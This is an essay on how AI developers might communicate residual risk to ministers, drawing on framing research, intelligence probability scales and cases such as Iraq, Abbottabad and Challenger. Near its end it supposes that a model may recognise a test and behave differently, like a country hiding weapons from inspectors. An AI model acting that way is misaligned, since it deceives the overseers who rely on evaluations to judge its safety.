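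If the hospital's letter-sorting model handles a million letters a day, a developer could express the same upper bound as "1 letter in 1,000" or "1,000 letters a day". Both are correct, but the second will probably sound worse, so a developer who wants to reassure and a critic can each pick the number that suits their case.

Another drawback of the "1 in N" format is that a bigger number means a smaller risk. A reader has to invert both fractions to compare 1 in 2,500 with 1 in 400, so it's easier to compare 4 in 10,000 with 25 in 10,000. *The 1-in-X Effect on the Subjective Assessment of Medical Probabilities* (Pighin, Savadori and colleagues, 2011) also found that people judge a risk to be larger when it is written as "1 in N", such as 1 in 200, than as an equal ratio with a larger first number, such as 5 in 1,000. Sirota and colleagues later replicated the effect, but found it smaller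 than the first studies had suggested.

The format of a probability affects professionals' decisions too. *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication* (Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor, 2000) reports an experiment in which forensic psychologists and psychiatrists decided whether to discharge a patient from a mental hospital. Some read that patients like him had a 20% chance of committing an act of violence, and 21% of them refused to discharge him. Others read that 20 out of every 100 patients like him would commit one, and 41% refused. One explanation is that "20 out of 100" makes people picture twenty violent patients, whereas "20%" makes them picture one patient who will probably be harmless. These were experts making a familiar kind of decision, so seniority is unlikely to protect a minister much from the same effect.

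Developers could instead compare an AI risk with a familiar one, such as driving. This can convey the risk's size, but people may also take it as an argument that anyone who accepts one risk should accept the other. In *What Do We Know About Making Risk Comparisons?*, Roth, Morgan and colleagues (1990) tested a guide for chemical companies that sorted comparisons by how acceptable the public would find them. Four groups judged 14 of the guide's examples, and their judgements did not correlate with its predictions. So developers cannot safely rely on their own sense of which comparisons people will find acceptable.

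### Gains and losses

In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to imagine a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 for certain and one with a one-third chance of saving all 600, and 72% took the certain option. Another group had the same choice described in terms of deaths, with 400 people dying under the first programme and a one-third chance that nobody would die under the second. Only 22% took the certain option. People tended to avoid the gamble when the options were described as lives saved and to accept it when they were described as deaths.

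Civil servants show the same tendency. *The Biases of Policymakers* describes experiments, adapted from classic studies of this kind, with staff of the World Bank and Britain's Department for International Development. Like ordinary people, the staff avoided risk when choosing between gains and sought it when choosing between losses. They were also reluctant to give up projects that money had already been spent on.

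A decision about an AI release has the same structure as the disease problem, because a delay has a fairly certain cost, while a release is a gamble that will probably turn out well. A minister may be more inclined to gamble if the developer describes the delay as a certain loss of $50 million, and more inclined to wait if the developer describes it as keeping the hospitals safe. Nobody has tested this with ministers, but the possibility is a good reason to give both descriptions.

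Verbal probabilities can have a similar slant. Wintle and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which almost three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment with "some possibility" of being effective as one whose effectiveness was "quite uncertain", even though other people gave the two phrases the same numerical probability. In a safety briefing, "it is uncertain whether attackers could do this" and "attackers might be able to do this" may reflect the same evidence but lead to different decisions.

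*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies these ideas to AI. It recommends clear visual material for senior officials without technical expertise, and warns that a risk may seem smaller to people who are told it will not happen 90% of the time. This advice is sensible, but it comes from general psychology and rests on experiments about subjects other than AI.

### Stated uncertainty and trust

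Developers may fear that admitting uncertainty will make officials trust them less. *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) provides the best evidence on this. It reports five experiments, including one on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in total. Participants read facts about subjects such as migration and global warming. Some saw only a single figure, some also saw a numerical range around it, and some read in words that the true figure could be higher or lower.

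People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the figure and its source fell only a little, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words. Vague warnings may have reduced trust more because, unlike a range, they leave readers to guess how wrong the figure might be.

On this evidence, a developer who says "between 2 and 8%" should lose less trust than one who says "about 5%, though this is uncertain". But the experiments used figures such as national statistics, whose publishers had no obvious stake in them. A minister might suspect a company of choosing a wide range to protect itself from blame, or might trust it more for admitting a weakness against its interest. The experiments don't show which reaction is more common, and they didn't involve officials.

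### Officials who receive numerical estimates

National security staff often avoid numbers, partly because they think an exact figure can make a guess look scientific and so encourage leaders to act on it. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) tested this in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* with 208 students at the US National War College, three quarters of them military officers, and 1,458 members of the public who took part online. Each person read three invented cases: a hostage rescue, a drone strike, and aid to local forces fighting an insurgency. Half saw the probabilities in words and half saw percentages. Everyone rated their support for each action from 1 to 7.

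In one version of the hostage case, analysts thought it "likely" (65%) that the hostages were in a certain compound. If so, special forces were "very likely" (80%) to get them out alive. There was an "even chance" (50%) that American soldiers would be hurt.

Giving probabilities as numbers instead of words lowered the public's average support for acting by 0.45 points. Among the War College officials, the drop was 0.10 points, which could easily be chance. A second group of 199 officials, at the Air University, read only a version of the hostage case above. Their support fell from 5.33 with words to 4.52 with numbers, and their willingness to wait for more information rose from 3.14 to 4.11.

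The two groups of officials reacted alike to the version of the hostage rescue that both read. Support for the rescue also fell by 0.92 points among the War College officials. Numbers had no clear effect on officials in the drone strike and aid mission cases. The experiment therefore does not support the fear that numbers encourage rash action, but the evidence that they make officials more cautious comes largely from one hostage story.

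The numbers in the hostage case may have encouraged caution because they can be multiplied. The rescue succeeds only if the hostages are in the compound and the soldiers get them out, and the chance of both is 0.65 × 0.80, or 52%. A plan that is "likely" and then "very likely" to work sounds much better than one that fails about half the time. The words may also have sounded more hopeful than the numbers, since Wintle's readers took "likely" to mean about 74% on average, compared with 65% in the hostage case. Friedman and colleagues leave open whether the caution came from weighing the risks more carefully or from a dislike of basing decisions on numbers.

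The same arithmetic applies to a developer with several safeguards. If it tells an official that each of three steps in its argument is "likely" to hold, the official may conclude that the whole argument is likely to hold. But if each step has an independent 70% chance of holding, the chance that all three hold is only 34%.

### Officials' own estimates

Officials also bring their own judgements to a briefing, and these tend to be too certain. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) collected 63,130 estimates at four defence colleges from 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. Each official estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true, such as "NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined".

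Statements that the officials gave a 90% chance of being true were true 57% of the time, and those they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. Some officials answered in words instead, and the statements they called "almost certain" were true only 68% of the time.

Friedman scored each official by the squared gap between the stated probability and the truth, counting a true statement as 1 and a false one as 0, so lower scores are better. Answering 50% to everything scores 0.25 (0.5²). The average official scored 0.28, and 68% of the officials would have done better by answering 50% every time. The statements they thought more probable were true more often, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit of this knowledge.

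Officials were about as overconfident as 775 members of the public who took the same survey as one of the groups of officials. In a smaller comparison in the 2017 paper, 98% of officials made estimates that were better than random guessing, compared with 81% of the public. This suggests that officials do know more about their field, but their expertise does not seem to have given them a good sense of the limits of their knowledge.

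Officials also tended to believe whatever statement they were asked about. Friedman asked half of them, for example, whether Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and asked the other half the reverse. The two average probabilities should add up to 100%. Across 280 pairs of questions, they added up to 110% on average, and the total was above 100% for 244 of the pairs. An official may therefore overestimate the chance that safeguards will hold if asked only about that, or the chance that someone will get past them if asked only about that instead. Asking both questions together makes the conflict visible.

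A short warning partly corrected this overconfidence. A randomly chosen group of officials spent about two minutes reading that earlier participants had been too certain, with a graph of the results. They scored 0.274 on average, compared with 0.291 for those who went straight to the questions (lower is better). They still did worse on average than if they had answered 50% every time. Friedman could not test whether the benefit lasted, because each official took only one survey.

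The people who write a briefing also need such training. In a second experiment, Friedman and colleagues asked the War College officials to estimate the answers to 35 foreign policy questions, using either percentages or seven verbal terms. Those who used percentages gave more extreme answers and scored 14% worse. The better half of the officials showed no significant difference, so the worse scores came mainly from people who were poor at estimating. A developer that asks its engineers for percentages should therefore find out how well each of them estimates.

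### How officials change their minds

People should change their beliefs more when new evidence is more precise. *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) tested whether they do, with 400 people at the World Bank, the Inter-American Development Bank and their workshops. About a fifth were government officials, such as programme officers and mid-level ministry staff, and the rest were researchers and aid organisation staff.

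In the main experiment, participants first assigned probabilities to the possible effects of an aid programme on school enrolment. Then they saw invented results from two studies, which were either better or worse than they had expected. Some saw a narrow confidence interval around each result, some saw a wide one, and some saw none. A confidence interval is a range that shows how precise an estimate is, so a wide one should persuade people less. Finally, participants assigned probabilities again.

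The participants changed their beliefs more in response to good news than to bad, and paid too little attention to the width of the interval. Vivalt and Coville compared them with an ideal reasoner who began with the same beliefs and followed Bayes' rule. Together, the two biases could lead participants to expect an effect almost 10% larger than the ideal reasoner would. Participants were also 95% sure that the true effect lay within a range that was 31% too narrow.

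Government officials initially expected more from the programmes than the researchers did, and were more certain of their expectations, despite knowing less about the subject. But the groups did not differ significantly in how they responded to new evidence. The experiment included only about 80 government officials, so it could have missed a modest difference.

People took somewhat better account of precision when they saw how many cases a study had covered than when they saw the equivalent confidence interval. For the hospital's letter-sorting model, this suggests saying "no errors in 3,000 letters" as well as giving the upper bound of 1 in 1,000. The number of cases is less helpful for red-teaming, where a large count, such as Anthropic's 198,000 attempts, can suggest far more precision than the test provides.

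It is unclear how the preference for good news would carry over to AI. An official who hopes to use a model may give too much weight to a reassuring test, but one who has already warned the public about it may prefer an alarming one. In both cases, the developer should ask what the official expects before presenting the result.

### Elected politicians

Politicians have stronger reasons than civil servants to defend a position, because they have often taken it in public. In survey experiments with 954 Danish politicians, Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues (*The Role of Evidence in Politics*, 2019) found that the politicians were more likely to misinterpret information when it contradicted their attitudes. More evidence made them rely on their attitudes even more, although the researchers had expected it to weaken this tendency.

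Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2018), in *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, gave decision tasks to serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel and compared them with other citizens. The politicians were at least as prone to common errors. They were more likely to persist with a failing course after spending money on it, and more attached to whichever option the researchers presented as the existing policy. Whether a choice was described in terms of gains or losses also strongly affected their attitude to risk.

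Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2020) report more encouraging results in *How Research Affects Policy*, based on work with 2,150 Brazilian municipalities and their mayors. Mayors and other municipal officials were willing to spend their own money to learn the results of studies, and they changed their beliefs when they learned the findings.

These findings are compatible, because the mayors were learning about measures such as reminder letters for taxpayers, and few of them can have staked their reputations on those. The Danish study suggests that politicians are harder to persuade with evidence once they have taken sides. If that holds for AI, a developer should explain a model's risks before a minister announces a policy on it, because afterwards even a longer report may do little to change the minister's mind.

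### Experiments about AI

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have given serving officials or legislative staff different statements of an AI system's remaining risk and measured what they understood. The nearest is in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), where 236 West Point cadets, who are future US army officers, judged from brief images whether aircraft were friendly or hostile. After each answer, the cadets usually received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change it. They read either that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" for the task or that it was still being tested and trained.

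That sentence is a simple assurance claim, and it affected the cadets, who changed their answer 8.5% of the time when the adviser had been extensively tested and 4.6% when it had not. Whether the adviser was a machine or a person made no significant difference. In a matched group of 702 young members of the public from nine countries, the claim about testing had almost no effect. The corresponding rates were 11.7% and 11.4%.

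Kahn and colleagues think this suggests that the cadets' trust was better calibrated. The cadets also followed wrong advice from the AI less often than the public did (3.9% of cases, compared with 9.0%), but they rejected correct advice about as often (44%, compared with 45%). Their training may have made them less likely to follow wrong advice but no more likely to accept correct advice.

The researchers chose at random whether each piece of advice was right, so the supposedly well-tested adviser was no more accurate than the other. The cadets could not know this, and it was reasonable for them to give weight to testing, but a single sentence with no number or test report nearly doubled how often they changed their answers. A developer's statement that it has "extensively tested" a model may affect an official in a similar way, whether or not the tests were any good.

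The comparison with the public has weaknesses. The public survey took place in 2022 and the cadets' in 2025, and people became much more familiar with AI in between. The cadets also got 77% of the practice images right, compared with 52% for the public, so they had more reason to stick to their first answers.

Other studies of AI messages measured attention or opinion. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) reports on emails sent in late 2021 to all of the roughly 7,300 state legislators in the United States. Some emails told a story, such as that of a man wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software. Others offered expert information, and the rest only introduced the organisation that sent them. Stories raised engagement by 30% over the plain introduction, and expert information raised it by about as much.

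Schiff and Schiff counted clicks and registrations for an online seminar, which measure legislators' attention but not their understanding. A story about a single attack on a hospital could likewise get a minister's attention without showing how likely such an attack is, and a vivid case can make people overestimate that likelihood.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience's median estimate of the existential risk from advanced AI, if developed unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70% after a talk and a two-sided conversation at Harvard. People who already knew more about the subject changed their estimates less. If the same is true of officials, whoever gives the first briefing will especially influence a minister who is new to AI. But nobody knows the true probability, so the study can't show whether the audience's estimates became more accurate.

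Researchers have mostly used opinion surveys to study policymakers. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) identifies only one earlier study of what American policymakers think about AI, a survey of 690 local officials about uses such as self-driving cars and automated surgery. Such surveys can show which risks worry officials, but not whether an official who reads "very low risk of sabotage" thinks of one chance in ten or one in ten thousand.

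### A survey and a real decision

Most people in these experiments were colonels or mid-level ministry staff, less senior than the officials who decide about AI, such as cabinet secretaries. Vivalt and Coville argue that they are still worth studying, because senior policymakers often have no time to read research and depend on staff like these to brief them. But this means an estimate passes through several people before it reaches the minister, and each may turn a number into a word or drop the range around it. An experiment in which one person reads one page does not measure this loss of information.

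Friedman describes his results as a measure of officials' intuitions, since people put less effort into a questionnaire than into a real decision. Officials might do better with more time and more at stake. Friedman cites an analysis of 1,514 forecasts by a Canadian government intelligence unit, which were not certain enough, the opposite of the error in his survey. Those analysts were doing their normal work, with time to think and colleagues to check it.

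Officials under pressure may not have that time. The cadets had only seven or ten seconds per aircraft, but their mistakes had no consequences for them. A minister who hears that a model may be helping criminals break into banks has to worry about the banks, the press and the prime minister, and may hear from a rival company the same day. None of the experiments combined real consequences with conflicting advice from people who had an interest in the outcome.

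In a real briefing, unlike in the surveys, an official who is unsure what "unlikely" means can ask. A survey cannot show how often officials do so, or whether they get a useful answer. In García Martínez's experience, British parliamentarians rarely objected aloud, which suggests that many listeners stay quiet.

Most important decisions also involve a group. Friedman notes that discussion can reduce individual errors, especially when members bring different information. It can also repeat or worsen those errors, particularly when all the members already hold similar views.

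## What happened when intelligence and engineering estimates reached leaders

In March 1951 the American intelligence agencies concluded in a joint assessment, known as a National Intelligence Estimate, that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies that year was a "serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that had approved the wording, what odds the board meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was startled, because he and his staff had thought the phrase meant much lower odds.

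Kent then asked the other board members what odds they had in mind when they agreed to the sentence. Their answers ranged from 20-to-80 odds to 80-to-20 odds, Kent recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). This was their office's twenty-ninth estimate, and he wondered whether the board had only seemed to agree for the past five months. If a company's managers have all approved the phrase "very low risk", asking each of them for a number could reveal similar disagreement.

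### Kent's scale and its opponents

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to standardize the vocabulary. They first assigned separate odds to each of eleven phrases, but the evidence was too rough for such fine distinctions, and readers would have missed them. Their final chart had five terms: "almost certain" (93%, give or take about 6 points), "probable" (75%, give or take about 12), "chances about even," "probably not" (30%), and "almost certainly not" (7%).

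Kent also wanted readers of a reassuring estimate to consider the chance that the bad outcome would happen. If analysts thought Castro was unlikely to try to shoot down an American spy plane, there was about one chance in four that he would try. A minister who hears that outsiders are "unlikely" to find a universal jailbreak could likewise work out the chance that they will find one.

He reserved the word "possible" for important events whose chances nobody could estimate, and banned writers from modifying it with adjectives, as in "serious possibility". Readers who saw the word on its own would know they needed a contingency plan, as long as writers didn't overuse it on trivial matters. Developers could use the word the same way for some kinds of hidden misbehaviour whose probability they have no good basis for estimating.

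Some colleagues pinned the chart to their office walls and others laughed at it. Kent called his opponents "poets" because they thought a writer could convey only a general impression of the odds. He admitted that they had one strong argument, that many readers are poets too and will miss a precise meaning however carefully the writer chooses the word. Most people in the Melbourne experiment never opened the table of meanings, which suggests that this argument was right.

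In a survey that the CIA published alongside Kent's article, people still disagreed about what "serious possibility" meant. Analysts most often said 60% and policy staff most often said 70%, but only about half of each group came within 10 percentage points of their group's most common answer.

In 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff reviewed a CIA plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs, and their reviewers put its chance of success at about 30%. The paper that went to President Kennedy left out the number and said the plan had "a fair chance of success". David Gray, the general who wrote the paper, later explained that his team had expected readers to take this to mean "not too good". Kennedy thought the odds were favourable and approved the invasion. He afterwards resented that his military advisers had not expressed their doubts more clearly.

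### The Pentagon's trial of percentages

In the 1970s the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) tried stating probabilities as percentages. *If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014) traces the idea to dissatisfied readers. Anthony Cordesman, an aide to the deputy secretary of defense, complained in 1975 that analysts buried the limits of their evidence in footnotes and annexes, and that readers often could not tell how reliable the data were. General Samuel Wilson, who took over the DIA in 1976, thought that if weather forecasters could use percentages, so could his analysts.

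In a trial that began in January 1976, the DIA added a percentage and a letter to judgements in some of its reports. The percentage gave the probability that the judgement was right, and the letter, from A to C, gave the analyst's confidence in the sources. When the trial ended, the DIA asked 750 readers for their opinion, and 128 replied. Most of them liked the percentages, which they said increased their trust in the agency's judgements. They had little enthusiasm for the letters. Because only 17% replied, the survey may have overrepresented people who cared about the subject.

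The agency dropped the letters in July and put percentages on every major judgement in one series of short reports. It continued to do so until at least August 1977, and probably for about two more years in some form.

Marchio found no document that explains why the practice ended, but the officials who had pushed for it had left, the deputy secretary in January 1977 and Wilson seven months later. Wilson's successor had doubted that explicit statements of uncertainty were feasible or useful. Few readers outside the Pentagon seem to have minded losing the numbers. In a 1977 study based on interviews with 97 producers and users of intelligence, nobody mentioned the trial as an example to follow. People seemed content with words such as "probably", although they admitted that readers understood these words differently.

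Some analysts also worried that a percentage would make a hunch look like a measurement. Don Mathis, who wrote these reports at the time, gave Marchio more practical reasons, saying that some analysts had too little training and that the agency didn't consistently check whether its judgements came true. Without those checks, it couldn't tell readers how well calibrated its percentages were. An AI developer that starts giving ministers percentages will have the same problem unless it records from the start whether its estimates come true.

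### Directive 203

Interest in how intelligence agencies express uncertainty revived after the attacks of September 2001 and the agencies' failure over Iraq's weapons. In 2004 Congress required them to evaluate whether their reports expressed uncertainty properly. The resulting rules are in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American agencies. The directive sets nine standards for how analysts reason and write.

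Analysts must describe the quality of their sources, including the age of the information, the source's possible motives and whether an adversary could be deceiving them. They must separate information from assumptions and judgements. If an argument depends on an assumption, they should state it and explain what follows if the assumption is wrong. They should name the signs that would change their minds.

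Under the standard on alternatives, analysts should assess other plausible explanations and outcomes, especially when an improbable event would have large consequences. Another standard, on changes of judgement, covers how analysts should compare a report's conclusion with earlier published ones and tell the reader about significant disagreements between agencies. The remaining standards cover relevance to the reader, clear argument, accuracy and the use of charts. Under the accuracy standard, analysts should not avoid difficult judgements to reduce the risk of being wrong.

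If these rules applied to a model's release, the developer would have to tell the minister things a summary might leave out, including whether the red-teamers tested an earlier version and whether the conclusion assumes that attackers have no better tools than the testers had. The developer would also have to say if it had rated the same risk lower three months earlier, or if its own security team disagreed with the rating.

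To express likelihood, analysts must use one of two sets of terms tied to seven probability ranges. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) describes a similar British scale, the Probability Yardstick.

| American term | Range | British term | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, or remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0 to 5% |
| Very unlikely, or highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
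| Unlikely, or improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance, or roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely, or probable | 55–80% | Likely, or probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely, or highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain, or nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

The British ranges have gaps between them, so an analyst who thinks an event has a 22% chance has to round up or down. The gaps discourage false precision and keep neighbouring terms distinct, but they leave no term for an even chance. The British authorities prefer words because most intelligence judgements aren't based on quantitative data, and a figure such as 55% could look too exact. That reason applies less to an AI developer reporting how often a safeguard failed in 10,000 trials.

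Under Directive 203, analysts also may not state a confidence level, such as "high confidence", in the same sentence as the likelihood of an event. An analyst should write "An attack is unlikely. We have high confidence in this judgement, because..." rather than "We have high confidence that an attack is unlikely", which gives no reason for the confidence.

British analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low after considering their information, how rigorously they analysed it, and how complex and changeable the situation is. They also state where the remaining uncertainty comes from and, where appropriate, how to reduce it. The UK government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards* is looser about assumptions than the American rules, because it provides that analysts "may", rather than "should", state an assumption on which a judgement depends.

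Both scales were still in force in 2026. The U.S. Intelligence Community lists June 2023 as the date Directive 203 was last approved. The amendments attached to the directive concern annual training and the office that hears complaints about analysis, and do not change the scale. The UK government had not changed its March 2025 guidance by June 2026. *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, argues that the upheaval in American intelligence is an opportunity to replace the US scale with one that serves readers and analysts better.

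### Whether the standards work

The rule on confidence has been hard to apply. In 2019 the US National Intelligence University reviewed the rule's history and found that agencies still defined confidence differently. All of them put the quality of sources first, but some also counted the number of assumptions or the difficulty of the question. Analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default. Officials had introduced the separate sentences because senior readers had complained for years about confusing statements, but the confusion continued.

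Likelihood and confidence depend on much of the same evidence. NIU gives an example with two imaginary countries. An analyst can reasonably write "Sylvania probably will invade Freedonia tomorrow" with moderate confidence. But if the analyst writes that Sylvania "almost certainly" will invade and then admits to low confidence, the reader should ask how such poor evidence could support near certainty. A developer who puts a risk at 0.1% with low confidence faces the same question and has to answer it. There may be a good answer, for example that such incidents are rare for every model.

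The best evidence on accuracy is the Canadian analysis that Friedman cites, *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014). It examined about six years of reports on the Middle East and Africa by 15 analysts in a government assessment unit. The analysts rated the likelihood of most of their forecasts from 0 to 10, and outside experts later checked what had happened. Of the 1,514 forecasts in the main analysis, 94% gave a probability above 50% to something that happened or below 50% to something that didn't. The forecasts' average squared error was 0.074, compared with 0.25 for someone who always answers 50%.

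The analysts' main fault was that they expressed too little certainty, especially on difficult questions and those that mattered most to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes could remove most of the error by reading the analysts' 75% as 90% and their 25% as 10%, and adjusting the rest of the scale similarly. They advise other organisations to study their own records before copying this correction.

These results may slightly overstate the unit's accuracy. About 16% of its forecasts had no number, because the analysts had used words such as "could" or "might". About a fifth of the forecasts with a number were worded too loosely for the experts to decide whether the event had happened. But even when Mandel and Barnes treated every forecast without a number as a 50% chance, the average error rose only to 0.097. Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, praised the work but worried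 about "apple-orange comparisons" with earlier studies in which experts had done much worse.

Mandel and Barnes (2017), in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, converted the verbal probabilities in a larger set of 2,013 forecasts into numbers and again found that the forecasts were very well calibrated but stated with too little certainty.

The Canadian work shows that analysts can be well calibrated about real events. It doesn't show that a standard scale made them so, because there was no comparable unit without one. Mandel and Barnes think that having to defend their forecasts to managers and sceptical readers may have helped the analysts. The work also doesn't show what those readers understood, because the unit removed the numbers before sending out its reports.

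Most intelligence organisations don't track their own accuracy, according to *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021). In *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?*, Riehle (2025) compares judging a report by whether it met the standards, whether it was accurate and whether it made a difference to a decision. Riehle considers all three measures imperfect. A report can meet every standard and still be wrong, or be accurate and have no influence on the decision.

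### Iraq's weapons, 2002

In October 2002, as Congress prepared to vote on war, American intelligence agencies completed a National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons in about three weeks. One of its main judgements was that Baghdad "has chemical and biological weapons". After the invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles of either.

The statement about chemical and biological weapons was an inference, but the analysts wrote it as a fact. The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded in 2004 that most of the estimate's major judgements were either overstated or unsupported by the underlying reports. It also described a "layering" effect, in which analysts built new assessments on old ones without carrying the earlier doubts forward. Much of the case that Iraq had mobile biological laboratories relied on one Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, whom the CIA had not been able to question.

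The estimate included confidence levels, but NIU notes that it never explained them. In March 2005, a presidential commission on the failure criticised the analysts for not adequately stating the assumptions behind their most critical judgements. One crucial assumption was that Iraq, which had hidden weapons from inspectors in the 1990s, was still hiding them. Analysts who believed this could read a lack of evidence as a sign of good concealment.

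Documents for leaders and the public left out more of the doubt. The CIA's public version of the estimate dropped phrases such as "we judge", which had marked some conclusions as opinions. The commission found that the president's daily intelligence briefs had been more alarmist than the estimate itself, and that their repetition made a few sources seem like many. In Britain, Lord Butler's inquiry found that the government's public dossier had not made clear how thin the intelligence was.

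A probability scale alone would not have prevented the error, because the analysts believed what they wrote and would probably have chosen "almost certain" on Kent's chart. A plain account of the evidence would have been more useful to the president. He could then have asked how many independent sources there were and what the agencies would expect to see if Iraq had destroyed its weapons.

AI developers can also base one judgement on another without passing on the uncertainty. Suppose a company finds no hidden misbehaviour in a model after a limited audit. It then describes the next model as similar to one "with no known problems", and a later report treats that description as established. The company may believe each statement, but a minister who reads the last report can't tell that its claim rests on one audit with an unknown detection rate.

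### The house in Abbottabad, 2011

By the spring of 2011, the CIA suspected that Osama bin Laden was living in a walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, but it had no photograph of him there and no witness. President Obama had to decide whether to send special forces into an allied country, and he asked his advisers how sure they were.

In 2011, intelligence officials gave President Obama numerical estimates of the probability that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad. According to Mark Bowden's *The Finish*, the leader of the CIA team put it at 95%. Others said 80%. Michael Morell, the agency's deputy director, said 60%, and some members of a group assigned to look for weaknesses in the case gave estimates as low as 40%. Morell told the president that the circumstantial evidence for weapons of mass destruction in Iraq had been stronger than the evidence that bin Laden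 was in Abbottabad.

Obama concluded that the odds were 50-50, and later complained that the probabilities had disguised the uncertainty instead of giving him more useful information. But his conclusion doesn't follow from the estimates he had heard, which were 40, 60, 80 and 95%. Their average is about 69%, and only one of them is below 50%. Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser, two of the researchers who tested numbers on military officers, made this criticism in a 2015 article. They argued that disagreement between advisers doesn't justify treating the odds as even, and that somebody should have combined the estimates for the president.

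An average is a sensible starting point when the advisers are about equally reliable and have seen the same evidence, as they largely had here. But it is a poor substitute for finding out why they disagreed. If Morell's figure was lower because he had lived through the mistake over Iraq, Obama could consider whether that lesson applied. If one adviser knew of a report the others had not read, Obama needed to hear about it.

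The advisers were therefore still uncertain at the final meeting, where nobody combined their views into a single estimate with an explanation of the spread. A minister could face the same problem if the developer puts a risk at 1%, a government institute at 5% and an outside critic at 20%. If the minister concluded that nobody knows anything, they would overlook the fact that all three think the event is improbable.

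Special forces killed bin Laden in the compound on 2 May. The success doesn't show that the 95% estimate was the best, because a single outcome is too little evidence to judge calibration.

### The shuttle Challenger, 1986

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the solid-fuel boosters, and hot gas had escaped through it. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the presidential commission that investigated, asked people at NASA how they had rated the chance of losing a shuttle on a given flight. Working engineers put it near 1 in 100, and managers put it near 1 in 100,000.

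In an appendix to the commission's report, Feynman wrote that the managers' figure implied NASA could launch a shuttle every day for about 300 years and expect to lose only one. A safety officer had found that 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman accepted that special care could bring the rate down to perhaps 1 in 100, but doubted that the technology of the time could achieve 1 in 1,000. Officials had treated a requirement as an estimate, replying that the old figures came from rockets without crews and that a crewed vehicle must have a probability of success very close to one.

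The shuttle's own record couldn't support their figure. Before the accident it had flown 24 times without losing a vehicle. By the rule of three, 24 successes exclude only failure rates above about 1 in 8. The engineers' estimate also needed other evidence, which they had from the history of rockets and the faults found in engine tests.

By the end of the shuttle programme in 2011, NASA had flown 135 missions and lost two shuttles, about one loss per 68 missions. If the true risk had been 1 in 100,000 on every flight, the chance of losing two or more would have been less than one in a million.

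The commission also found that the officials who made the final decision to launch didn't know about the recent history of trouble with the seals or the engineers' original advice against launching. On the evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching below 53°F (12°C) because they feared that cold rubber would seal too slowly. The forecast was far colder. After NASA managers challenged the advice, Thiokol's managers asked for a break in the conference call, overruled their engineers and recommended a launch.

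Thiokol's engineers had also not presented their evidence in the most convincing way. During the discussions, people looked mainly at flights with seal damage, which had taken place at both low and high temperatures. The pattern became clear when the commission added the flights without damage. Seals had shown heat damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above. Officials need to hear about both failures and successes to see such a pattern.

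Managers had an official figure with no sound basis, the argument about the cold took place two levels below the officials who made the decision, and nobody charted the clearest comparison. A cautious phrase such as "some risk from low temperatures" would not have fixed any of these problems. The launch officials needed to know that the engineers who built the boosters had advised waiting.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

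Intelligence analysts don't sell what they assess. Directive 203 requires them to keep their judgements independent of any preferred policy, and an ombudsman hears complaints about political pressure. The Canadian analysts were too cautious, which makes sense because they suffered if they were confidently wrong and gained little from being bold. An AI developer has commercial motives that those analysts lacked, so the analysts' good record is no reason to trust the developer's numbers.

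Thiokol's position was closer to an AI developer's. The presidential commission concluded that the company's managers had reversed their advice to accommodate a major customer. But NASA knew Thiokol's boosters well and employed many engineers who could question the company, while a ministry that wants to use an AI model may have nobody who can question its developer.

AI developers also have less excuse than intelligence agencies for offering a judgement where they could have made a measurement, because they can test their product. A developer can run a model a million times, plant faults to see whether its auditors find them, and let outsiders repeat the work. Kent's board could not rerun 1951 to see how often Yugoslavia came under attack, and the Soviet leaders might not have made up their minds.

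Some questions about AI risk resemble intelligence questions, such as how long criminals will keep attacking a safeguard. A model that recognises a test may behave differently during it, much as a country may hide weapons from inspectors. The intelligence rules on sources, assumptions and possible deception suit these questions well.

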